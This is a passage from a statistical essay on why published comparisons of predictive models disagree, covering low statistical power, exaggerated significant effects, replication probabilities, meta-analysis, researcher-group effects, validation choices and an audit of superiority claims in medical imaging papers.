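The results in the second row match a true d of 0.2 with 30 cases in each group, for which the standard error of d is about 0.26. An estimate then has the wrong sign 22% of the time, so two estimates have opposite signs with probability 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 34%.

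Outliers made the small effect very hard to detect. Shepperd writes that they reduced the share of replications that agreed in direction to under a third, but that figure counts only the pairs in which both estimates were positive. Including the 938 pairs in which both were negative raises it to 51%, hardly better than chance. The outliers also increased the standard deviation. Judging by the share of negative estimates, the true effect was only about 0.05 standard deviations in this version, so calling it "small" overstates it.

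The simulation overstates how often results reverse when both models predict the same cases. With 30 paired cases, a d of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, two studies would find effects of opposite sign about 24% of the time, falling to about 1% at a correlation of 0.9. Reversals are therefore mainly a problem for small studies of models that fail on different cases.

Estimated effect sizes vary as much as verdicts do. In Shepperd's version with a small effect and no outliers, 44% of the experiments estimated a negligible effect, 38% a small one and 11% a medium one, while 6% found at least a small effect in the wrong direction. Researchers who compared only these labels would also see conflicting results.

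### Why significant results exaggerate small effects

With 30 cases in each of two separate groups, an observed d has to be at least about 0.5 to reach significance. If the true d is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.5 times the true value.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. The next table applies their method to four designs, assuming normally distributed estimates.

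| True effect and sample | Power | Two studies disagree on significance | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1, 30 cases per group | 7% | 13% | 6.1 | 14% |
| d = 0.2, 30 cases per group | 12% | 21% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Paired effect of 0.2, 77 cases | 42% | 49% | 1.5 | below 0.1% |
| Paired effect of 0.2, 200 cases | 81% | 31% | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

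Studies with the lowest power disagree least about significance because nearly all of them find no significant difference. But their rare significant results are the most misleading. Gelman and Carlin say that exaggerated effect estimates become a problem when power falls below 0.5, and estimates with the wrong sign when it falls below 0.1.

They developed the method in response to a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but the standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of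 the time.

An exaggerated first estimate makes later studies look like failures. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and a first study, with 30 cases per group, reports a typical significant estimate of 0.63. A second team plans a replication using 0.63 and calculates that 40 cases per group will give 80% power. The actual power is about 15%, so the replication will probably find no significant difference, and the two papers will seem to conflict even if both analyses are correct. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise researchers to base the assumed effect on wider evidence rather than on a single promising study.

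### How likely a significant result is to repeat

In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) asks how often a significant win for one classifier would be followed by another in an exact replication with new data. An exact replication has the same power as the original study, whatever p-value the original produced. That power depends on the true effect, which is unknown, so Berrar uses the observed effect as an estimate.

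A simplified version of Berrar's calculation assumes that the test statistic is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a test statistic of 1.96. If the statistic's true average is also 1.96, half of all replications will exceed it, so the chance of a second significant result is 50%. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to 2.58, which gives a 73% chance. Berrar's own figure for p = 0.01 is about 75%, far below the 99% that many researchers assume.

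Such estimates are very uncertain. In one of his examples, classifier A beats B on 29 of 44 data sets, with p = 0.0488. The estimated probability of another significant win is 57%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 99%.

Berrar recommends a p-value threshold of about 0.003 for researchers who want a 95% chance of replication. He tested this in four sets of simulations on artificial data. Two compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine on 20 and 44 data sets. One compared a support vector machine with a copy of itself that received the true answers for a few test cases. The last compared a support vector machine with a random forest. He made the difference between the classifiers gradually larger and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. The p-values at which about 95% of the replications succeeded ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0043 and averaged 0.0028.

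That threshold does not apply to every design. In the simplified calculation, p = 0.003 gives a replication probability of only 84%, and reaching 95% requires a p-value of about 0.0003. Berrar's designs reach 95% at a larger p-value because their test statistics are distributed differently. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, a p-value of 0.0028 corresponds to a t of about 4.1, while a replication needs a t of only 2.26 to be significant.

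The calculation also fails when the first result was lucky. In one group of Berrar's simulated experiments, naive Bayes typically won on 15 of 20 data sets, and the win was significant in 537 of 1,000 runs. In 90 runs it won on 18 data sets, with p = 0.0004. A researcher who saw only one of those 90 runs would estimate the replication probability at 99%, although the true figure was about 54%.

A stricter threshold does not help much if studies stay the same size. For a paired effect of 0.2 on 77 cases, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.003 reduces power from 42% to 11% and raises the exaggeration ratio from 1.5 to 2.0. Researchers would announce fewer false winners, but they would also miss more real differences and overstate the ones they found by a larger factor.

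The choice of test can also cause disagreement. In the same 1,000 runs, the signed-rank test gave a significant result 778 times, compared with 537 for a test that only counted wins. Bouckaert, in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, had already advised against tests that only count wins, because their results often changed when he randomised the same data differently.

### Can small effects explain the published splits?

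Of the seven software engineering studies that compared a company's own records with those of other companies, four found a significant advantage for the company's own records and three found no significant difference. This looks much like the result of a single modest effect, since studies with a power of 50 to 60% typically split this way. The studies don't contradict one another, though a reviewer might call the evidence mixed.

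The five-five-five split between experts and formal models is harder to explain. The next table shows what studies with 77 paired cases would find under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Significant for A | Not significant | Significant for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 0.2 everywhere | 42% | 58% | 0.01% |
| The models are equally good everywhere | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| The true effect varies between data sets, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 33% |

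If one model is consistently but only slightly better than another, many studies will find no significant difference, but almost none will find the worse model significantly better. Even if the models were equally good, the chance that at least five of fifteen independent tests would significantly favour the experts is about 1 in 40,000. If researchers had used significance tests to declare every winner, small effects alone could not explain the split.

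However, most of the fifteen studies reported no tests. If researchers choose winners by comparing averages, small effects can lead to conflicting conclusions much more often. Under the conditions of Shepperd's simulation without outliers, the worse model has the better average 22% of the time, and it would win in five or more of fifteen studies about one time in five. If the reviewer also treats close results as ties, an even three-way split is quite possible, especially when the true difference is near zero or the studies have fewer than 30 cases.

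Another possible explanation is that the true difference varies, as in the last row of the table. Experts may be better in some companies and models in others. Jørgensen found such a pattern. In four experiments, the models were not calibrated to the organisation whose projects they predicted, and the experts did better in all four. In four others, the models were calibrated and did as well as the experts or better. But the experts in three of these were students, and those in the fourth received information in an unfamiliar format, so the pattern may be due as much to what the experts knew as to how well the models fitted.

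Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, found a weaker version of the pattern in sixteen studies. Poorly calibrated models did worse than the average expert in four studies, did better in one and had mixed results in another. Highly calibrated models did better in four, did worse in two and had mixed results in three.

Mair and Shepperd (2006) report in *Looking at Comparisons of Regression and Analogy-based Software Project Cost Prediction* that the 20 published comparisons of regression and analogy had little consistency in method or outcome. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from real differences between the comparisons, which would remain even if every study had thousands of cases, but we can't tell how much from a list of which method won each comparison.

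### Why counting votes fails

Reviewers who count votes sort studies into wins for A, wins for B and ties, and accept the largest group as the answer. If the studies have low power, adding more of them can make this answer more likely to be wrong. If one model is better but each study has only 42% power to detect the difference, the majority of 15 studies will find no significant difference 74% of the time. With 101 studies, the figure rises to about 95%. The reviewer becomes more confident that the models are equal, although the combined data would easily show that one is better.

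Counting votes also ignores the size of each study and of each difference. In Jørgensen's 2007 review, experts were more accurate in ten studies and models in six. One study had 14 observations and another had 140, yet each counted as one vote. Twelve of the studies reported an average relative error. When Jørgensen weighted these by their number of observations, the average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. When he removed one laboratory study with very inaccurate estimates, both averages fell to 78%.

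His weighted average shows that a ten-to-six vote is compatible with almost no difference in accuracy. However, the average relies on a measure that favours low estimates, and a single study can dominate it.

### Combining the estimates

In a meta-analysis, a reviewer averages the effect sizes themselves and gives more weight to the more precise studies. The usual weight for a study is 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its effect size. If all the studies estimate the same true effect, the pooled estimate is

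d = Σ(wᵢdᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with a standard error of 1/√(Σwᵢ),

where dᵢ is the effect size in study i and wᵢ is its weight.

Here is an invented example with two paired studies of 77 cases each.

| | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Study 2 | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Both studies pooled | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.01 |

If we look only at significance, the first study found that one model was better and the second did not. The effect sizes differ by 0.20, but the standard error of that difference is 0.16, so there is no good evidence that the studies really disagree (p = 0.21). Together they suggest that one model has a small advantage.

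Reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals reveals this overlap. It does not reduce sampling error, so the estimates of 0.30 and 0.10 would have been just as far apart if both papers had reported them in full. Only more cases, less noisy measurements or a more efficient design could have brought them closer. Full reporting changes the conclusion readers draw and gives reviewers the numbers they need for pooling.

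Santos and colleagues simulated how much pooling experiments improves estimates of effect size. For experiments with 36 developers each and a true d of 0.5, 95% of the individual estimates fell between −0.14 and 1.19. When they pooled six experiments, the range narrowed to 0.23–0.79. With a true d of 0.2, they needed to pool twelve experiments, or 432 developers, before the range lay entirely above zero. Pooling gave about the same estimates as a single large experiment with the same total number of people.

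They also describe an experiment that researchers at a Spanish university ran five times between 2001 and 2005, with 27 to 39 students each time, to compare two techniques for finding faults in programs. Two of the results favoured one technique and three favoured the other, and none was significant. The pooled d was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. The five results are therefore reasonably consistent with a small difference or none, even though they differ in sign.

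### When the true effect varies

The formula above assumes that all studies share one true effect. Santos and colleagues instead recommend a random-effects model, in which each study has its own true effect. The analysis estimates the average of these effects and their standard deviation, τ. If τ is zero, sampling error is enough to explain the disagreement. If τ is large, the true effects differ between studies, and researchers can look for the reason.

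This distinction matters to someone choosing a model. In the earlier table, the third assumption had an average effect of 0 and a τ of 0.5. A very large meta-analysis would estimate the average precisely, but the true effect on a new data set could be anywhere from about −1 to 1. One model would be clearly better on most data sets, even though the two perform equally well on average, so the user would need to know which kinds of data suit each model.

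A few studies are not enough to estimate τ well. The Spanish experiments showed no variation beyond sampling error, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of variation due to real differences ran from 0 to 78.5%. The interval was this wide even though the experiments used the same design and the same type of student. Published comparisons of predictive models usually differ more from one another.

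### What would count as a contradiction?

Before announcing that a replication has failed, researchers can calculate the range of results that sampling error would allow. For an original effect of d, the 95% prediction interval is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the original and the replication. It is wider than the confidence interval because the replication has sampling error too, and about 41% wider if both studies have the same size. With 30 cases per group and an original d of 0.2, it runs from −0.52 to 0.92. A replication could find a medium effect in the opposite direction and still be consistent with the original.

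Shepperd applies this idea to three published replications in software engineering.

| Question | Original effect | 95% prediction interval | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy or regression for estimating effort | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.53 | −0.10 |
| Adjusting estimates by analogy towards the average | −0.18 | −0.84 to 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Effect of good design on understanding object-oriented systems | 1.43 | 0.05 to 2.76 | 1.09 |

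In the first two rows, the replication has the opposite sign from the original, and a reviewer counting votes on the basis of averages would record two contradictions. All three replications fall inside their prediction intervals, so by this standard they confirm the originals. (Shepperd had to work out the first interval backwards from the replication, because the original lacked the necessary figures.)

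He does not find this reassuring. When an interval includes almost any plausible result, a replication that falls inside it adds very little. The weakest original studies are the easiest to confirm because their intervals are widest. For the third question, he pools the two studies and gets a d of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.61. This estimate is more useful than knowing that the second study confirmed the first, although it assumes that both had the same true effect.

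Shepperd concludes that replications waste scientific resources, particularly if they have low power or omit important figures. He wants researchers to run independent studies of important questions and combine them by meta-analysis. The criticism is fair if a small replication reports only success or failure. But the same study can improve a pooled estimate, so its value depends partly on what its authors report. Santos and colleagues take this view and encourage replications as small pieces of evidence.

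Earlier reviews had located well over 100 replications in software engineering, but Shepperd found that few reported any measure of spread. Without one, researchers cannot calculate a prediction interval or a standardised effect for pooling.

Selective publication can also bias the pooled estimate. If journals accepted only significant results from studies with 30 cases per group and a true d of 0.2, the pooled estimate would settle at about 0.6, and each new study would narrow the confidence interval around that wrong value.

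## What else makes comparisons of predictive models fail to replicate?

Sampling error would make studies disagree even if they were identical in every other way. Real studies also differ in who runs them, which data they use, how they prepare and divide the data, and which random numbers the computer draws. They may measure accuracy differently too. For example, the MMRE measure is biased towards low estimates, which favoured analogy on Telecom1.

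Some of these differences cannot change which model ranks higher. Suppose one team gets scores of 0.30 and 0.32 for models A and B, and another gets 0.45 and 0.47. The teams' scores are far apart, but B leads by 0.02 in both studies. The ranking can reverse only if something affects the two models differently. Much of the evidence on failed replications does not separate effects that shift both models' scores equally from effects that change the gap between them.

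### Who does the research

In 2014, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, in *Researcher Bias*, tried to explain why studies of software defect prediction disagree. They collected 600 results from 42 studies published between 2002 and 2010. Each result is the score of a classifier that sorted parts of a program, such as files, into defective and defect-free. The studies had used many different measures, so the authors recalculated every score as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

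MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of defective and defect-free files that the classifier gets right, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of defective files it misses. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. For example, suppose 20 of 100 files are defective and a classifier flags 20 files, half of them correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, no better than declaring every file defect-free, and its MCC is 0.375. The 600 results had an average MCC of 0.31.

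The authors then estimated how much of the variance in MCC was associated with the research group, the data set, the type of classifier and the type of measurements it was given (such as the size of a file or how often the file had changed). They put researchers in the same group if co-authored papers linked them, which gave 23 groups.

| Source of variance | Share when analysed alone | Share in the combined analysis |
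|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Input measurements | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Classifier | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Interaction of group and classifier | | 6.6% |
| Interaction of group and data set | | 1.0% |
| Unexplained | | 43.6% |

According to the abstract, "It matters more who does the work than what is done." The paper suggests that this is because groups differ in expertise and researchers unintentionally favour certain results.

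The combined analysis may overstate the group's importance. When two factors overlap, this kind of analysis assigns their shared variance to whichever one the researcher enters first. Group went first because it explained 31.01% of the variance when analysed alone, against 31.00% for data set. In the reverse order, data set would have kept its 31% and group would have received less. The paper also reports that a model without the group explains 35% of the variance, compared with about 56% for the full model. The group and its interactions therefore add about 21 percentage points, although the table attributes nearly 39 to them.

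Also, 15 of the 23 groups contributed only one paper, so for those groups nobody can separate the researchers' influence from that of anything else specific to the paper.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on “Researcher Bias”*, objected mainly that research groups tend to reuse the same data sets and measurements, so an effect of the data can look like an effect of the group. To hold the data constant, they analysed only the results for Eclipse, a set of programming tools, and found that the group mattered less than the input measurements.

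*Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, 2017) disagrees, pointing out that the Eclipse results were only 21% of the total and came from seven groups. It includes a similar analysis of the results for NASA software, which made up 58% of the total.

| | Eclipse | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 126 | 351 |
| Research groups | 7 | 14 |
| Variance associated with group | 3.6% | 21.2% |
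| Variance associated with input measurements | 17.8% | Same type throughout |
| Variance associated with classifier | 2.4% | 4.9% |

In both sides' analyses, the type of classifier accounts for little of the variation in published scores, never more than about 8%. The analyses do not settle how much the researchers themselves contribute. Even the NASA results could have other explanations, because "NASA" is a family of data sets, and groups may have chosen different members or cleaned them differently. In their reply, Shepperd and colleagues accept that the group is probably a proxy for many factors, including expertise and preferred methods of analysis. The word "bias" in the original title therefore goes further than the evidence. A better test would be for several groups to analyse the same data without knowing which model produced which results. Shepperd and colleagues recommend both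 joint studies and blind analysis.

The interaction between group and classifier matters most for comparing models, because it means that different groups get their best results from different classifiers. A group that gets high scores with every classifier still ranks them in the same order as everyone else. The interaction accounts for 6.6% of the variance, five times as much as the classifier itself (1.3%). Shepperd and colleagues quote a complaint from the 1990s that many researchers have a "pet" algorithm they know well and are less expert in its rivals, which would produce such an interaction.

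As a rough estimate from the published variances, a typical gap between two types of classifier is only about 0.02 or 0.03 in MCC. That gap varies from one group to another with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

### The data and how researchers prepare them

The experiment in which defect predictors transferred successfully in only 4% of 622 project pairs shows how much projects differ. It is weaker evidence that rankings change, because two predictors could both fail on a new project and still rank in the same order.

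Keung, Kocaguneli and Menzies (2013), in *Finding conclusion stability for selecting the best effort predictor*, ranked 90 predictors on 20 data sets, using seven measures of accuracy and testing the differences with the Wilcoxon test. They concluded that stable rankings were possible after all, with regression trees and methods based on analogy performing best. A regression tree predicts a project's effort from the answers to a series of questions, such as whether the team has more than ten people.

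An overall ranking can be stable even if the order changes from one data set to the next, because averaging over 20 data sets and seven measures removes much of the variation. The ranking is good evidence about which methods to try first, but a company with one data set may still get better predictions from a lower-ranked method.

Each of the 90 predictors combined a learning method with a way of preparing the data, such as taking logarithms. One nearest-neighbour method (a form of analogy) reportedly fell by dozens of ranks when only the preparation changed, although published accounts disagree about the exact ranks. Two studies of "nearest neighbour" could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they prepared the data differently.

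Ranks can exaggerate such a change, however. Suppose the average errors of 90 predictors are normally distributed around 1,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 50. If a predictor in the middle of the list gets worse by 50 hours, its error grows by only 5%, but it drops about 31 places. A reader would need to see the errors as well as the ranks to judge whether the choice of preparation matters in practice.

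### How a study divides its data

Researchers also have to choose how to split their data for training and testing. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, in *An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models* (2017), found 183 defect prediction studies that described how they did this. Of these, 89 used k-fold cross-validation and 83 used a holdout, which reserves part of the data for testing.

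The choice of how to estimate accuracy can matter a great deal in small data sets. In one study, a logistic regression was trained on 300 parts of a NASA program, 63 of them defective, and its accuracy was estimated in twelve ways. The estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.73 on the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen defect-free one. When one popular form of cross-validation was repeated 100 times, the estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 with samples of 300 parts and from 0.69 to 0.70 with samples of 1,000.

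The main experiment used 18 software systems and three types of classifier. The researchers drew a sample from each data set, estimated a classifier's performance from the sample alone, and compared that estimate with the classifier's performance on the rest of the data. They did this 1,000 times. Splitting the data only once gave estimates with 46–229% more bias and 53–863% more variability than the best methods. The researchers recommend the out-of-sample bootstrap, which trains a model on cases drawn at random with replacement, tests it on those not drawn, and averages the results of many repetitions.

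An error in the estimates matters less if it is the same for both models, because it cancels out of the comparison. But some validation methods favour particular models. The .632 bootstrap adds 0.368 times a model's score on its own training data to 0.632 times its average score on cases left out of training. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that this method works reasonably well for some classifiers but is quite biased for random forests, probably because random forests make very few errors on their training data.

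| Model | AUC on training data | AUC on cases left out | .632 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Logistic regression does slightly better on new cases, but a study using the .632 bootstrap would show the random forest ahead by five points. A larger sample would make this wrong result look more certain unless it also reduced the bias.

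The study ranked the validation methods with its own version of the Scott–Knott test, which divides a list of averages into groups that differ significantly. The original test can separate methods whose difference is trivial, so the modified version (Scott–Knott ESD) merges two groups if Cohen's d between them is below 0.2. It also takes logarithms of the data first, to reduce skew.

Even with merging, rankings are unstable near the cut-off. If the true d is exactly 0.2, about half of large studies will estimate it above 0.2 and rank the two methods separately, and the rest will merge them.

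### The period tested

Ordinary cross-validation ignores dates, so it may train a defect predictor on software released in 2010 and test it on software from 2009. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, call this "time-travel". They re-tested five methods that learn from some projects and predict defects in others, on releases of 14 open-source projects from 1999 to 2009. They trained each method only on earlier releases and tested it on later ones, with a six-month gap between them.

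Software can change a lot over such a period. In one project, Xalan, 15% of the classes (units of code) had defects in version 2.4 in 2002, and 99% had defects in version 2.7 three years later.

The study used four ways of choosing how much past data to train on and how much future data to test on. It ranked the methods by combining four performance measures, including MCC.

| Method | Average MCC with dates respected | Rank in ordinary cross-validation | Ranks in the four time-based set-ups |
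|---|---|---|---|
| Nam15 | 0.230 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Amasaki15 | 0.148 | 3 | 3, 2, 4, 3 |
| Ma12 | 0.138 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Watanabe08 | 0.126 | 5 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| CamargoCruz09 | 0.116 | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Nam15 leads by about 0.08 and always comes first. The other four methods are within 0.03 of one another, and most of them change places. The contrast is even clearer within each set-up, where the methods were ranked again for every date used to divide past from future. The standard deviation of Nam15's rank was between 0.24 and 0.37, while for the others it was between 0.86 and 1.15. Assigning the other four to places two to five at random each time would give a standard deviation of about 1.12.

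Nam15's consistency may have another cause besides the size of its lead. It flags code in which unusually many measurements are above the median, so it may depend less than the others on what it learned from a particular period.

It is also unclear how much of the reshuffling is due to time itself. Some projects appear only in the early years and others only in the late ones, so comparing periods usually means comparing different projects too. When Bangash and colleagues analysed the earlier and later years separately, the results varied more, but each half also had less data. For every method, at least two of the four measures differed significantly between the time-based tests and ordinary cross-validation, yet all the differences were negligible or small by Cliff's delta. Bangash and colleagues reply that testing on the past is wrong whatever the effect size. That is a good reason to take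 dates into account, but it does not show that ignoring them has misled many researchers about which method is best.

### The random seed

*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (Rayegan, Li and Menzies, 2026) measures how much a model's predictions depend on the random seed, using 127 optimisation problems, most of them from software engineering. A typical problem is to find the settings that make a database run fastest. The paper's program, EZR, measures the results of a small number of settings and builds a decision tree to predict the rest.

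They ran EZR 20 times on each problem with different random seeds, then compared the 20 predictions for each of 100 test cases per problem. They counted the runs as agreeing on a case if the standard deviation of the predictions was less than 0.35 times the standard deviation of the true values. The runs agreed on 364 of the 12,700 cases (2.9%) with the default settings and 1,740 (13.7%) with improved settings. With a looser threshold of 1 instead of 0.35, they agreed on 32% of cases with the default settings and 66% with the improved ones.

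The improved settings also gave better recommendations, ranking among the statistically best on 119 of the 127 problems, compared with 74 for the defaults. The main changes were to measure 50 examples instead of 20 and to choose those examples differently.

The remaining disagreement is harder to remove. The most stable methods that Rayegan and colleagues tried group similar cases and predict the median of each group, but even with these methods, runs agreed on fewer than 51% of cases. The team takes this as "evidence (not proof)" that the data limit how far runs can agree, because the data are noisy and many different models fit them almost equally well.

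Part of that limit comes from the researchers' choice to let each run measure only a small number of examples. Two runs trained on different sets of 50 examples out of thousands will produce different models, so much of what looks like an effect of the seed is ordinary sampling error in the training data. Agreement between runs is also a poor goal by itself, because a model that always predicted the same number would give identical results in every run and be useless.

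The study measured how consistent one program's results are from run to run, not how often two programs swap ranks, but its figures give an idea of that risk. It scores recommendations on a scale where 100 is the best available result and 0 is the median. With the improved settings, the standard deviation between runs averaged 13.6 points. Suppose two programs each vary this much, and a researcher compares them on one problem.

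| True gap | Wrong winner with one run each | Wrong winner with 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | 12% |
| 20 points | 15% | Almost never |

(The table assumes independent runs with normally distributed scores.)

Unlike most of the other causes here, variation from the random seed is easy to deal with. A researcher who has the computing time for more runs can average their results to reduce this noise as much as necessary, although the average still applies only to the data sets tested.

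### Who repeats the study

*The role and value of replication in empirical software engineering results* (Shepperd, Counsell and Ajienka, 2018) reviewed 28 articles that repeated earlier experiments. The articles covered 75 research questions, 60 about predicting effort and 15 about pair programming, in which two programmers share a computer. The review recorded whether the researchers who ran each replication said they had confirmed the original result.

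| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one author in common with the original | 44 | 8 | 5 |
| Independent authors | 7 | 11 | 0 |

The odds of confirmation were 44 to 8 when the teams shared an author and 7 to 11 when they did not. The odds ratio is therefore (44/8)/(7/11), or 8.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.58 to 29.0. It falls to 5.32 if the undecided results count as failures to confirm.

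The review describes the original researchers as about eight times as likely as independent researchers to confirm the original results, but this confuses odds with probabilities. Leaving out the undecided cases, the original researchers confirmed 85% and independent researchers 39%, so the original researchers were about 2.2 times as likely to do so, which is still a large gap. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because several questions often came from the same article and their answers are unlikely to be independent.

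Sampling error affects replications by the original authors and by outsiders alike, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them. Bias is one explanation. Another is that the original authors know how they ran the first study and can repeat it more closely, while outsiders unintentionally change something important. Researchers may also be less willing to publish a failure to confirm their own work.

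Deciding whether a replication confirmed the original result also takes judgement. Most of the articles relied on significance tests, and Shepperd and colleagues found that researchers rarely explained what would count as confirmation. If the original effect was small and imprecisely estimated, the original researchers and an outsider could disagree in good faith about whether a weak result in the same direction was a confirmation or a failure.

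### Small effects and the other causes

Most of these causes do more damage when the true difference is small, so they are compatible with small effects as an explanation. In defect prediction, the gap between two classifiers varies by about 0.05 in MCC from one research group to another. If the average gap is 0.02, two groups will favour different classifiers about 45% of the time, even if sampling error is zero. If the average gap is 0.10, they will disagree only about 4% of the time. Nam15's steady lead over four rivals that were closely matched with one another fits this pattern.

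Testing more cases reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the effects of one group's expertise, one way of preparing the data or one biased validation method. One group with 100,000 test cases can report a very narrow confidence interval around a gap between models that other groups would not find, because the interval covers only the variation that the study sampled. To learn how much a result depends on the group or the data preparation, researchers need results from several groups or several ways of preparing the data.

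Even a large difference may not replicate. Bangash and colleagues chose their five methods from an earlier benchmark of 24, which used more data sets and more types of classifier. Nam15 ranked lowest of the five in that benchmark, and Watanabe08 and CamargoCruz09 were among the best. The order was almost reversed on the 14 open-source projects, where Nam15 led clearly in every set-up.

When two studies favour different models, the reversal may reflect a real difference between their settings, and each study may be right about its own data. Better statistical reporting cannot and should not remove such a difference. If one study finds a d of 0.5 in favour of model A and another finds 0.5 in favour of model B, both with narrow confidence intervals, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be the projects, the researchers or the preparation of the data.

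In the 2014 meta-analysis of defect prediction, the interaction between research group and classifier may include some real differences of this kind between data sets. The analysis found no significant interaction between classifier and data set, and Shepperd and colleagues argue that there would have been one if some classifiers worked only in some contexts. But groups tended to use their own data sets, so a classifier that suited certain data could also look like one that suited certain researchers.

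## How often do published claims of superiority rest on small differences?

A claim that one model beats another can be weak because the researchers ran no significance test, so the lead could easily be due to chance. It can also be weak because the lead is statistically significant but too small to matter. Recent audits measure the first problem much better than the second, since it is easy to check whether a paper contains a test, but judging whether a gap matters requires some idea of what the model is for.

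### Medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were mainly about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation, which means marking the outline of an organ or tumour. More than 80% of the papers in each group claimed that a new method outperformed competing methods, usually by printing its score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

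The median gap between the best and second-best methods was only one percentage point of accuracy for classification and 0.01 on the Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

A claim can be right even if no statistical test supports it, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper, the probability that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first. They could do this only for papers that reported the size of a separate test set and the accuracy or Dice score of at least two methods.

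| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers audited | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with enough information for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of these | 53% of these |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of these | 25% of these |

The shares of claims that are false are probably far lower than 86% and 53%. If a paper has a 10% probability of a false claim, there is still a 90% chance that its method is better. The probability can never exceed 50%, because the method did come out ahead. Taken at face value, the figures in the table imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims and between 9% and 23% of the segmentation claims are false, which is still a large share.

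### The assumed overlap between models

For classification, the calculation sorts the test images into four groups: those that both models get right, those that only A gets right, those that only B gets right, and those that both get wrong. Only the second and third groups, which contain x₁ and x₂ images, help to show which model is more accurate. The calculation starts by treating every division of the images into the four groups as equally likely, then updates on the results. Among images that exactly one model gets right, A's true share then follows a Beta distribution with parameters x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1. The probability of a false claim is the probability that this share is below one half.

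Published accuracies reveal the difference between x₁ and x₂ but not the two numbers themselves. To get those, one also needs the overlap, which is the share of images that both models get right:

x₁ = n × (A's accuracy − overlap) and x₂ = n × (B's accuracy − overlap).

Papers rarely report the overlap. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five neural networks on twelve medical tasks, and used the median, 0.67. The next table shows how much the choice of overlap can matter for two models with accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images.

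| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | 55 | 50 | 0 | 31% |
| 425 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 23% |
| 440 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 11% |
| 445 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 2% |

An overlap of 0.67 is impossible for these two models, because they must both be right on at least 79% of the images. In such cases the audit used the nearest possible value, which here gives the first row. That row assumes that the two models never misclassify the same image, although an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The audit makes this assumption whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 1.67, so its estimates for accurate models are probably too high.

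This weakens the finding about probabilities above 30% more than the one about probabilities above 5%. For a one-point lead on 500 images, the probability stays above 5% as long as the second model is right on at least two images that the first gets wrong. The audit also repeated the analysis with overlaps of 0.47 and 0.83, the quartiles from the twelve tasks, and reached the same conclusions.

For segmentation, the calculation is essentially a paired t-test, which requires the standard deviation of each method's Dice scores and the correlation between the two methods' scores. The audit used a correlation of 0.67, the median among 19 methods on a public set of ten tasks. Most papers didn't report standard deviations, so the audit estimated them from the average scores. If both standard deviations are 0.197, a gap of 0.01 in average Dice score on 62 images gives t = 0.49 and a 31% probability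 of a false claim.

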